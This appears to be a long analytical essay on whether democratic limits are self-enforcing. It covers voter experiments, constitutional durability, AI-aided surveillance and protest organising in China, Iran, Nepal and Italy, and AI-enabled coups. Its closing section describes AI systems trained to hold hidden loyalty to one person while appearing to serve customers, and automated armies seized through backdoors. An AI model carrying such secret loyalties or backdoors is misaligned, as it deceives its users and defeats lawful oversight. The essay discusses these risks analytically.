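Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, surveyed 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent chose 16 times between two fictional candidates for a state legislature, whose age, race, party, policies and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of his party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or supporting the closure of polling stations where the other party was strong. His opponent's profile listed something neutral instead, such as service on a committee that set the legislature's schedule.

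In Graham and Svolik's experiment, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. That would be enough to lose a close race, but many of the pairs of candidates were unlike those in real elections. Some pairs had two Democrats, and others had a Republican who was to the left of the Democrat. The penalty shrank as they removed the less realistic pairs.

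| Contests counted | Share of the vote lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 11.7 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 |
| The same, with different policies | 7.3 |
| The same, with the Republican to the right on both policies | 3.5 |

The last figure is based on few choices, and its margin of error runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but that this average hides a different pattern in an important subset of contests.

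Party loyalty explains much of the leniency. When neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their own candidate had taken one, 54.8 per cent still did, so about 13 per cent of the candidate's supporters defected. Among respondents who had been willing to vote for the other party's candidate, 34 per cent defected when that candidate took an undemocratic position. Democrats and Republicans applied this double standard about equally. Both also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

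Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a model in which every voter dislikes undemocratic behaviour but also cares about policy. Place voters and candidates on a line from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. A voter at *x* values a candidate at *X* at

−*a*(*x* − *X*)² − *dM*,

where *a* is the weight she puts on policy, *d* is the weight she puts on democracy, and *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if he is not. Suppose that *a* is 1, *d* is 8, and the candidates stand at 3 and 7. If both respect democracy, the candidate on the right wins everybody above 5. If he alone does not, he loses the voters between 5 and 6, which is a tenth of the electorate if voters are spread evenly. Now move the candidates apart, to 1 and 9. He loses only those between 5 and 5.5. The voters value democracy as much as before, but the alternative has become more objectionable to them.

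For Graham and Svolik, democracy is self-enforcing when politicians expect that, if they behaved undemocratically, enough of their own supporters would desert them to cost them the election. If 3.5 points of a candidate's vote share move to his opponent, the margin between them changes by about 7 points. Only 5.1 per cent of US House districts in 2016 were close enough for such a shift to change the winner, compared with 15.2 per cent in 2018.

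A real election gave similar results. In May 2017, on the eve of a special election for Montana's only House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most Montanans vote by absentee ballot, and nearly all those ballots were already in. Graham and Svolik measured the change in Republican support since November 2016 among election-day voters, who could have heard the news, and subtracted the change among absentee voters, who could not (a method called difference-in-differences). In the 87 precincts they studied, the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the two-party vote on election day by about 3.6 points. Their estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and none in a precinct that had been 76 per cent Republican. Gianforte won by six points, and he would probably still have won, but only narrowly, if absentee voters had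 known about the assault and reacted in the same way.

Neither study tests the coordination mechanism directly. A voter choosing between two candidates does not have to guess what other people will do, because she should vote for the one she prefers whether or not anyone joins her, and the secret ballot protects her from retaliation. Graham and Svolik measured something closer to *v*, the amount a beneficiary would give up to see a ruler stopped. For most partisans, it was less than the loss from electing the other party, which supports Madison's fear about majorities more than Weingast's hopes for beneficiaries.

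But voting for the other party is a drastic way to object. The eighteen legislators from President Yoon's party who voted to end martial law did not have to put the opposition in power. In *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, Aarslew (2026) looked for milder reactions in three experiments with about 8,800 Americans. When respondents read that their own party had won an election through ballot fraud or misinformation, the share intending to vote for the other party rose by only 6.4 percentage points. Their attachment to their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 8. Supporters whose attachment has weakened this much might stay at home or refuse to defend the party in a crisis, but the experiments did not test this.

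### What voters count as a violation

These experiments assume that voters recognise a violation and decide to tolerate it. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many never face this choice, because they adjust their idea of democracy to suit their politics. They find reasons to see a politician's breach of a democratic rule as democratic when it gets them a policy they want, and to call proper conduct undemocratic when it serves a policy they dislike. According to DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains*, Krishnarajan found this across 22 democracies and the whole ideological spectrum.

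Graham and Svolik anticipated part of this criticism. One to three weeks before the main experiment, they asked respondents to rate various practices, and the vast majority rated the positions later used in the experiment as undemocratic. Replacing the researchers' classification with each respondent's own ratings barely changed the results. People could therefore recognise a violation in the abstract, but they may not have seen one when a candidate they liked was responsible, which is when Krishnarajan expects them to change their minds.

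The difference matters for a theory about focal points. A clearer constitution will not help if partisans knowingly let their own side cross a limit, but a limit that is harder to reinterpret might help if they are persuading themselves that it has not been crossed. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites evidence that voters punish several specific violations across party lines and divide most sharply over voter-identification laws. Supporters of those laws say they prevent fraud, so it is easy to find a reasonable-sounding argument that they do not cross a limit. Aarslew's results fit this pattern. When a party redrew electoral districts to its own advantage, which is often legal, only about 2 per cent more of its supporters said they would vote for its opponents.

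Some disagreement about whether a government has broken the rules is sincere. PoliSciData describes a candidate-choice experiment in Poland by Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen, who found that people's ideas of democracy affect whether they recognise violations and therefore whether they punish them. Someone who thinks democracy means majority rule may see nothing wrong when a government overrides a court.

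A trusted referee could narrow these disagreements, as Gowder suggested with his newspaper editor. In Aarslew's third experiment, partisans thought less of their party after reading in a friendly news source that it had gerrymandered, but tended to discount the same story from a hostile source. The difference was small, but if it is real, countries where each side has its own news sources lack the common referee that the baker and the innkeeper relied on.

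### Expecting the other side to cheat

In Weingast's model, citizens who benefit from a ruler's violation resist it partly because they expect others to help them when they are the victims. A voter who thinks the other party would never do the same for her side has less reason to punish her own party's violations. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Alia Braley and her colleagues present evidence that people vote away democracies they value partly because they believe their opponents will undermine democracy first.

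Researchers can test this by correcting the belief. FORRT, a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication in Germany by Freitag and colleagues (2025), who corrected voters' mistaken beliefs about other parties' commitment to democracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.25 among people who received no correction and 0.19 among those who did. The correction did not change anyone's policies or give anyone more power, so this is the best survey evidence that expectations of other citizens affect whether people defend the rules. However, the experiment measured attitudes and did not require anyone to resist a ruler.

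The idea also did well when tested alongside others. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals submitted by academics and activists, and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, using scales from 0 to 100. Twenty-three reduced hostility towards the other party, by up to 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. The most effective of these six corrected people's beliefs about the other side's views of democracy. The largest reduction was 5.8 points, from an average of 26.5 without treatment.

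Getting partisans to like each other more is therefore a different task from getting them to respect the rules. This fits Weingast's model, in which the merchants can despise the farmers and still defend them. The two tasks overlap somewhat, because treatments that reduced hostility also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates.

Warning people that democracy might collapse ranked second of the 25 treatments at reducing support for undemocratic practices, but last at reducing support for partisan violence. Fear of collapse can give people a reason to keep the rules, but it may also convince them to strike before the other side does.

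All these effects come from a single online session. Voelkel and colleagues did not expect one exposure to change anyone's views for long; they wanted to learn which beliefs matter. A campaign would have to keep correcting those beliefs while politicians kept giving people reasons to distrust the other party, and sometimes the distrust would be justified.

### Obeying rules that opponents set

Hardin's theory also requires people to follow rules when the other side is in power. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, tested this on 8,340 Americans in May 2024, around the presidential election that November, and in April 2025. Each participant started with 20 coins and lost one every second until pressing a key. The rule was to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no punishment,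 while following it cost about 12 coins.

| Who set the rule | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| The experimenter | 57.8% |
| A supporter of the participant's own party | 52.6% |
| A supporter of the opposing party | 52.3% |

The rule-setter's party made almost no difference, and the results were stable across all three periods. Personal distance mattered slightly more, with compliance at 50.3 per cent among participants who felt distant from the rule-setter and 55.7 per cent among those who felt close. Even when the rule came from an opponent they felt distant from, about 48 per cent complied. Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter, by contrast, found that polarization mattered. The results may differ because people resent an opponent restricting their own choices more than they resent an abstract instruction about coins.

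Suri and colleagues tested individual obedience, which differs from joint resistance. Their result is reassuring about Hardin's kind of acquiescence, since losers who readily follow their opponents' rules are easier to govern peacefully. But if half of people follow a pointless rule at their own expense, a ruler who breaks the constitution may also find many who follow his orders without being bribed or frightened.

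### How long constitutions last

Unlike surveys, which record what people say they would do, cross-national data show how constitutions have fared, though seldom why. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) assembled data on national constitutions back to the eighteenth century and studied how long they survived. Only half lasted more than nine years. If the risk of a constitution ending were the same every year, it would be about 7 per cent a year. Alberts and colleagues reported a longer half-life of sixteen years, but for democratic constitutions only.

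Elkins and colleagues found that social and political crises endanger constitutions, but that some design features substantially lower the risk. Constitutions tend to last longer when many groups take part in making them and when they are detailed and reasonably easy to amend.

The coordination theory would recommend broad participation. The finding about detail is harder to reconcile with the views of Klochko and Ordeshook, who wanted short provisions. Perhaps citizens can rely on a long constitution if a court tells them what it means, as Hadfield and Weingast suggested. Groups that expect a constitution to last also have more reason to spend months negotiating its clauses, so that expectation could explain both the length of the text and its survival. The advantage of easy amendment partly reflects how survival is counted, because a country that can amend its constitution has less need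 to replace it.

Survival is also a poor measure of whether rulers keep to the limits. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, and it lasted 41 years, including those of Stalin's mass executions. A country can also replace a constitution peacefully because everyone wants a better one. The study therefore tests a pattern that this theory and several others predict.

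### Rights with an organisation behind them

Chilton and Versteeg came closer to the question in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), which examined whether governments respect six political rights. They distinguished individual rights, which a person can exercise alone, from organisational rights, such as the rights to form unions and political parties. Using data from 186 countries, they found that countries with organisational rights in their constitutions protected those rights better in practice. They found no such association for individual rights.

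Their book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), extended the argument. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* summarises their finding that constitutional rights to unionise, form parties and practise a religion are associated with better outcomes, while guarantees of free speech, free movement, education and healthcare, and bans on torture, are not. These results are averages across many countries, so a free-speech clause may help in some of them and be ignored in the rest.

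Chilton and Versteeg argue that violating a right has to hurt the government politically, and that a union or church has both the means and the incentive to inflict that harm. They call organisational rights self-enforcing. Unconnected individuals find it much harder to hurt the government politically.

If coordination is the mechanism, an existing organisation should help, because fewer decisions have to match. Suppose that a strike will work only if all 100 workers at a factory join, and that each independently has a 95 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is about 0.6 per cent. If the workers instead belong to five union branches that decide for their members, and each branch independently has a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance rises to 77 per cent. This assumes that members follow their branch, which is more likely if the union can shame or expel strike-breakers.

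A strike vote in a crowded hall also makes it common knowledge how many will join. A union outlives its present officers, so it has reason to care about future violations, and it will notice at once if the government bans it. A torture victim is usually alone in a cell, and the people who might protest on his behalf may not know what has happened or who else would join them.

The cross-national figures are not enough to confirm that organisations work in this way. A union can also defend its rights by hiring good lawyers or by delivering votes to a party that needs them, and neither requires thousands of people to guess what the others will do. It is also hard to tell whether the constitutional rights themselves have an effect, because a country with strong unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution and would probably respect them anyway. Chilton and Versteeg used a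 statistical method that reduces this bias by taking account of previously unobserved information, but no method applied to existing constitutions can remove it as reliably as assigning rules at random in a laboratory.

Even if organisations enforce their own rights, they may not enforce anyone else's. A church that can freely hold services has little selfish reason to defend a jailed journalist, and the government may offer it favours to stay quiet.

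### Constitutions that rival parties approve

Weingast argued that a constitution is easier to defend when it protects every group whose help is needed. Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer tested a related idea in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021), using constitutions that countries with competitive elections adopted between 1900 and 2015. They asked whether political elites with separate bases of popular support had agreed on the text, or whether one group had been able to impose it. Hungary's 2011 constitution, which passed with only the votes of Viktor Orbán's governing alliance, is an example of the second.

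Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer used difference-in-differences, as Graham and Svolik did in Montana, but compared changes in democracy across countries. They found that constitutions that came from a plural agreement were more likely to improve liberal democracy. Their explanation is that when no group can dictate the text, each insists on protections against whoever governs next. They presented this as an alternative to the view that direct public involvement in constitution-making is what deepens democracy.

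This gives some support to Weingast's claim about pacts, but the method controls only for fixed differences between countries. Parties share the drafting of a constitution when none is strong enough to do it alone. The same balance of strength could restrain the next government whatever the document contained, because its rivals would still have the voters, money and organisations that had won them a part in the drafting. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where the balance later shifted but the text stayed the same. If the agreement itself coordinates people, some of the restraint should remain after the shift.

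## How AI changes people's ability to act together against a ruler

Artificial intelligence (AI), which includes software that recognises faces and software that reads and writes text, could shift the balance of strength between a ruler and his opponents without any change to the constitution. In Weingast's game, the balance would shift if challenging the ruler became more dangerous, or if the farmers became less sure that the merchants would join them, even if the ruler had no more soldiers than before.

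### The cost of a challenge

A protester's risk depends on how harsh the punishment is and how likely he is to receive it. Suppose that 100,000 people march, and that anyone punished loses 100 in the units of Weingast's game. If the police can trace and punish 1,000 of the marchers, the average loss per marcher is 1. If face recognition raises that number to 5,000, the average loss rises to 5, although the punishment is no harsher and 95 per cent of the marchers still escape it.

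In Weingast's repeated game, a beneficiary will challenge the ruler only if their discount factor is high enough. Raising *c*, the cost of challenging, from 1 to 5 raises that threshold from 1/4 to 1/2. Most people probably meet either threshold, so this change alone might not stop many beneficiaries from challenging.

The higher *c* discourages challenges more when the groups are unsure of each other. If the ruler has wronged both groups and they interact only once, a group that challenges him loses *c* whether or not the other group joins, and recovers its 6 only if the other group does. It should therefore challenge only if it thinks the chance that the other group will join is at least *c*/6.

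| Cost of challenging | Confidence a wronged group needs in the other (single meeting) | Discount factor a beneficiary needs (repeated game) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 7 | No confidence is enough | 0.57 |

When *c* is 5, the farmers have to be nearly certain of the merchants.

That makes false messages more effective. Suppose that merchants who promise to join a challenge keep their word nine times in ten, but the ruler uses software to send convincing promises in their name. If one promise in ten is fake, the promises farmers receive are kept 81 per cent of the time. That is more than enough for the farmers to join when *c* is 1, but slightly too little when *c* is 5. To keep them at home when *c* is 1, the ruler would have to fake more than four-fifths of all promises.

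A ruler also gains from knowing who resisted. In the laboratory, Cason and Mui found that beneficiaries challenged the ruler less than half as often when he could identify them.

Good predictions would make bribes cheaper too. Imagine 100 merchants, 20 of whom will help the farmers unless they each receive 3 units of money, while the other 80 will stay at home for half a unit each. A ruler who cannot tell them apart has to pay everyone 3 units, or 300 in all. If he could tell them apart, he would pay only 100, with 60 going to the first group and 40 to the second. He could also target his threats, frightening only the few people whom others follow.

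### Face recognition and unrest in China

All those numbers are invented. The best measurement of AI's effect on real protests comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They used news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for face-recognition systems bought by the police and other security agencies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

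Local security agencies bought more face recognition technology in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because a simple comparison between places could make it look as if face recognition caused protests.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. Protests are more likely in some weather conditions, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They used these patterns to predict how much unrest each place would have in each quarter. Then they tested whether the same favourable conditions produced less unrest where the security agencies had already bought a lot of face recognition.

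Earlier purchases did weaken the effect of protest-friendly weather. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in these purchases cut the effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in face recognition and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them. Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools also made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

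The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In the basic analysis, the main result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent threshold. It meets the usual 5 per cent threshold once the analysis accounts for differences in population. The weather is outside anyone's control, but places chose how much to buy, so those that bought a lot may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none explained the result.

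The study also doesn't show why people stayed at home. Police may have used the technology to find organisers and stop them beforehand. People may have feared that a camera would identify them, or they may have expected everyone else to be afraid and seen no point in going alone. In the game, the second explanation corresponds to a higher *c* and the third to a lower *p*, while the first doesn't require anyone's expectations to change. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before governments could use language models to read what protesters write.

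### Monitoring, censorship and shutdowns

Face recognition can identify people in a crowd that has already formed, while software that reads messages could find them before they gather. Governments have long been able to intercept their subjects' letters and calls, but somebody had to read the letters and listen to the calls. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

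*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool. According to promotional material that the users drafted, the tool could send reports on protests abroad to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The users also had ChatGPT analyse screenshots announcing protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The paper also describes Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects forbidden material online and monitors those who share it. These cases show what governments and their contractors want from AI, but not how many protests it has prevented.

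Academic research gives some idea of how easy it has become to classify political messages. Alvisi and Tesconi (2026), in *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation*, used a commercial AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label messages from Italian protest chats on Telegram by political leaning, attitude to the protests and promotion of violence or hate. They removed the senders' identities before giving the text to the model, but a security service could leave them in. Nobody checked the labels against human judgments, which weakens the study and would be dangerous if police relied on such labels.

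The most drastic measures against protesters in 2026 did not depend on AI. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual internet survey by the American organisation Freedom House, describes how Iran put down nationwide protests in January. The authorities killed thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 30,000, and imprisoned about 50,000, including some who had only posted messages of support. They also shut down almost the whole internet for 20 days. Compared with killings and mass arrests, better cameras add little to the danger of challenging a ruler.

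A second internet shutdown in Iran, which began in February when the United States and Israel attacked the country, lasted about 88 days. By May, telecommunications companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance. A shutdown normally hurts the ruler's friends as well as his enemies, because both use the internet to run businesses and call relatives. Selling access spares a privileged few from this harm, which brings the shutdown closer to divide and conquer. Russia has similarly listed approved websites and services that internet companies should keep running when they cut off everything else, though users reported that some of these also went down in May 2026.

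Access Now, a group that campaigns for digital rights, recorded 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* attributes 125 of the 2025 cases to armed conflict, so the total does not measure attempts to stop protests. But the United Nations agency UNESCO warned, in a statement that UN Geneva (2026) reported, that governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections. Governments also arrest people for what they write online. Freedom House found such arrests in a record 57 of the 72 countries it surveyed in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*.

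Democratic governments also watch organisers. Vesteinsson reports that United States federal agents extensively surveilled online activists mobilising against immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

A total shutdown has a drawback for the ruler because, when every phone in a city goes dead, it is common knowledge that the government has done something drastic. If software removes only the messages that give a time and place to meet, most people never learn that anything is missing. AI should make this selective censorship cheaper, and it may prove more dangerous to joint resistance than blackouts. Researchers can count blackouts, but invisible censorship leaves so little evidence that this forecast is hard to check.

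The possibility of fakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In May 2026, police in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí arrested two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the state's governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Citizens who cannot tell whether the gang or the governor is right have no shared event to react to, even if each has a private opinion.

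### Protests organised online

In Nepal, a visible act of censorship helped bring down the government that ordered it. On 4 September 2025 the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, banned 26 social media and messaging apps, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. His government said the companies had failed to register as the law required. Many young Nepalis thought the real purpose was to silence them, because they had been using the apps to share videos of politicians' children showing off expensive holidays and luggage.

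In Weingast's terms, Oli's social media ban wronged both groups at once. Nepal has about 30 million people, and Facebook alone had 13.5 million users there in 2024. Families also relied on social media to reach relatives working abroad, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*. The ban therefore hurt people who had no quarrel with the government, and they knew about it without being told.

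The ban also failed to stop people from talking. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* notes that it initially missed Discord, an app mainly used by video gamers. Organisers used a Discord server called Youths Against Corruption to agree on slogans, times and places. Others downloaded tools to get round the block, or Bitchat, which passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth without an internet connection.

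About 30,000 people gathered in central Kathmandu on 8 September, and 19 young people died that day. Gyawali (2026) recalls in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* that raw footage of the shooting was soon everywhere online, and that the next day's crowds were no longer only young people. The killings must have made protesting seem more dangerous to everyone, but they also showed everyone that others were outraged, and in Nepal the second effect was evidently stronger. Protesters burned the parliament building and Prime Minister Oli resigned. In all, 74 people died.

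Members of the server then voted on who should lead the country. Of the 154,300 members, some of whom lived abroad, 7,586 took part, and half of the voters chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September.

A poll on the chat app Discord gave protesters in Nepal one name to put forward as leader when they might have put forward several, and the generals accepted it. A poll can work as a focal point in this way without being representative. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, that news reports of Nepal electing a leader on the app were a "dangerous oversimplification", since probably fewer than 5 per cent of Nepalis used it. Nieman Reports' *Nepal's Discord Revolution and the Press* says that the army stepped in and convened the negotiations over an interim government, in which some of the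 protesters took part.

Nepal is also not a simple case of citizens enforcing a constitution, because the president appointed Karki by extra-constitutional means (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). People who can coordinate well enough to remove a ruler can also coordinate to ignore the rules for replacing him. Nepal did hold an election in March 2026, in which Balendra Shah, the former mayor of Kathmandu, beat Oli in Oli's own constituency by almost 50,000 votes. Early results put Shah's party on course for a two-thirds majority, which is what Viktor Orbán used to rewrite Hungary's constitution.

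The Italian protests that Alvisi and Tesconi studied show how quickly people can now organise and how little may hold them together. In October 2026 a social media campaign called Italia in Piazza urged people to demonstrate against low wages and the rising cost of living. When its WhatsApp community reached the membership limit, one account created a national Telegram chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. Ten days later thousands demonstrated in several cities.

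Clashes with the police and looting followed in Milan, Turin and Bologna, and the movement split. One new chat group accused the original organisers of tolerating racism and called for protests every Saturday. The original chats became inaccessible on 20 October, which their administrators blamed on Telegram, and some of those administrators opened a replacement group within hours. It attracted 1,165 users on its first day and rejected violence. Only about 7 per cent of the users the researchers could observe in either new group appeared in both. The model classified 1.7 per cent of messages in the more radical group as promoting violence or hate, compared with 0.14 per cent in the other.

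The organisers had worked out where and when to meet, but not what to do next. A union or a party usually has procedures for deciding that. The Italian network had six staff accounts, and its founder was the only human administrator of eight chats. A network like this is easy to shut down and easy to rebuild, but doing either doesn't make its members agree. The Italians were also protesting about the cost of living, not a breach of the constitution, so their case is better evidence of how fast people can gather than of whether they will defend a constitutional limit.

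### What AI could do for citizens

Phones and chat apps were the tools that mattered in Nepal and Italy. AI could help with much of the organising work that goes with them. *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (2026) draws on interviews with Bangladeshis living abroad, who organised protests in their host countries during an uprising at home. They compiled portfolios and research reports in global teams, and asked Palestinian activists where to protest and which member of Congress to approach. Language models can translate, summarise and draft such documents in minutes, which should matter most to groups that cannot afford staff.

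AI might also help people preserve and sort evidence of abuses. During a five-day internet blackout around Tanzania's election in October 2025, people filmed security forces shooting civilians. The activist Maria Sarungi told Access Now that she and others released the footage in small batches, and that it became essential for documenting the crackdown once the blackout ended. Software could match such clips by place and time far faster than volunteers can, but it could also match the faces of the people running away.

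AI would help most by letting people find out what others intend to do. For example, a service could collect pledges to join a strike, hide the names, and announce the strike only if 10,000 people had signed. Nobody would risk anything by signing first, and everyone would learn at the same moment that enough others had signed. AI isn't essential for this, but it could explain the plan in each person's language, answer their doubts and look for pledges that come from machines. The service would fail if people suspected that the government ran it, or if the government could flood it with fake signatures.

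There is little controlled evidence on how much such tools would achieve. The closest is Cason and Mui's finding that responders resisted together far more often when they could write freely to each other. Those participants wrote their own messages and knew that a real person would read them. An AI assistant might make the messages more persuasive, or it might make them less credible, because a moving promise that took no effort to write is weaker evidence of commitment. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant to some groups but not others.

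AI systems may also come to act as referees of whether a ruler has broken the constitution. If millions of people ask the same model about a president's actions and all get the same answer, it could do the job that Gowder imagined for a trusted newspaper editor. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects most AI systems that do legal work to be built on a handful of underlying models, which he considers a danger because their mistakes would be the same everywhere. But this uniformity could help people coordinate, since a shared answer is more useful for that purpose than several clever ones that conflict. However, a ruler would have only a few companies to pressure, and a model that adjusts its answers to please each user would not give people a shared answer.

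The evidence so far suggests that AI has probably helped rulers more than it has helped the people resisting them. The Chinese study measured a reduction in unrest, while the benefits to citizens are mostly inferred, plausibly, from older technology. This difference could arise because governments' use of AI is easier to study, since government contracts leave records and protesters who use AI well have good reasons not to publicise it.

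### Perfect enforcement

No police force catches everyone who breaks the law, and resistance has often depended on that. Kolt argues that AI could for the first time make possible what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has called perfect enforcement, in which the authorities detect and punish even the smallest offence. Kolt warns that people living under unjust laws could then no longer resist through civil disobedience, the deliberate breaking of a law in protest, and that people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could get their case to court.

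If enforcement were perfect, the police would trace and punish all 100,000 marchers in the example. The average loss from taking part would rise from 1 to 100, far more than the 6 that a wronged group stands to recover, and joining a large crowd would no longer make anyone safer. Imprisoning 100,000 people would be difficult, but fining them automatically or freezing their bank accounts would be much easier.

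Detection alone would not end civil disobedience, because many who practise it want the authorities to know. In 1963, Martin Luther King publicly defied a court order against marching in Birmingham, Alabama, expecting to go to jail, and his arrest helped the campaign by drawing attention to it. Perfect detection is a greater threat to secret resistance, such as hiding people from the police or printing a banned newspaper. Open disobedience would be in more danger from software that prevented the offence, because there would be no arrest to draw attention. Such software might block a known activist from buying a train ticket on the day of a march.

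A ruler might also prefer to enforce the law selectively. Most people occasionally break minor rules. A government that could detect every offence could overlook those of its supporters and prosecute those of its critics, and each prosecution would look lawful on its own. The government could then make the tailored threats described earlier, and other people would find it hard to recognise them as transgressions. Kolt does not make this argument, but he warns that automated enforcement would give unprecedented legal power to whichever companies or governments control the AI systems.

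The same technology could in principle detect breaches by officials, and Kolt expects AI to strengthen the rule of law in some ways as well as weaken it. Which laws the systems enforced, and against whom, would depend on who gave the orders. He is forecasting what AI systems more capable than people would make possible, and no government has yet come close to perfect enforcement.

### Rights that mark the limit

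One response is to write new limits into constitutional law before AI is everywhere. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, note that automated systems already help decide who receives welfare, who gets housing and how immigration claims proceed. They regard these decisions as acts of government, which need authority from the people they affect. They base their proposal on early modern Protestant writings about when subjects may lawfully resist a ruler.

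Mei and Broyde would let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils accept or reject automated systems within their own areas. Individuals would have a constitutional right to refuse to submit to a system that imposes moral views on them while appearing neutral. Mei and Broyde say that this right "marks the outer limit of lawful power." People could invoke it before a system had harmed them, as long as the threat of interference was credible.

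The coordination theory gives some support to acting early, because if people wait until a ruler has used a surveillance system against them, it may be too dangerous to object. Giving local bodies a say should also help, since Chilton and Versteeg found that rights are better protected when an organisation has a reason to defend them.

The right to refuse is a weak focal point, though. People will disagree about whether a welfare algorithm imposes a moral view and whether a threat is credible, and even someone sure of her own answer might not know how many others share it. A narrower rule, such as "no face recognition at demonstrations" or "no internet shutdowns", would work better as a signal because it leaves much less to argue about, just as a fixed election date is easier to defend than a right to good government. The ban on shutdowns is the better signal of the two, because everyone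 notices when the internet stops working, while a camera looks the same whether or not it is identifying faces. A ban on face recognition would therefore need inspectors whom people trusted to announce a breach.

Bangladesh has tried the simpler kind of rule. Sheikh Hasina's government routinely cut off the internet during opposition rallies, and did so again during the uprising that removed her in August 2024. In December 2025 the interim government passed an ordinance that reportedly prohibits shutdowns, and Vesteinsson records the country's first year without one since 2016. It is too early to credit the ordinance for this, because the people who might have ordered a shutdown had lost power. The government had also not published the final text by the time of the survey, so citizens could not yet rally around its wording.

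## Whether limits can hold when rulers no longer need people's cooperation

A ruler still needs some of his subjects to work for him, however closely he watches them. Soldiers must obey when he orders them onto the streets, officials must process the arrests, and taxpayers must earn the money that pays for both. President Yoon's martial law collapsed within hours partly because soldiers and police carried it out half-heartedly. If machines could do these jobs, even citizens who trusted one another completely might be unable to stop a ruler who broke the constitution.

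### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, examines this danger from AI systems that can control robots and surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such systems would be far more capable than those available when the report was published. Today even a dictator needs thousands of people to run his army and ministries, and any of them may refuse an order, stall or talk to a journalist. Machines could replace them, and somebody could make the machines loyal to one person, so that they carry out that person's orders even when the law forbids it.

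This loyalty might be open. A president could insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their designers might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, especially if a threat of war left little time for argument. The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could have its systems train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve the customer, and each generation could pass on this loyalty until an army bought one of the systems. Even without robots in the army, a few people who kept the strongest AI to themselves might use it to build secret weapons.

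A plotter could stage a coup with only part of an army automated. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the rest of the army did not intervene. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that plotters could take over an automated army through a hidden backdoor or instructions an insider had slipped in.

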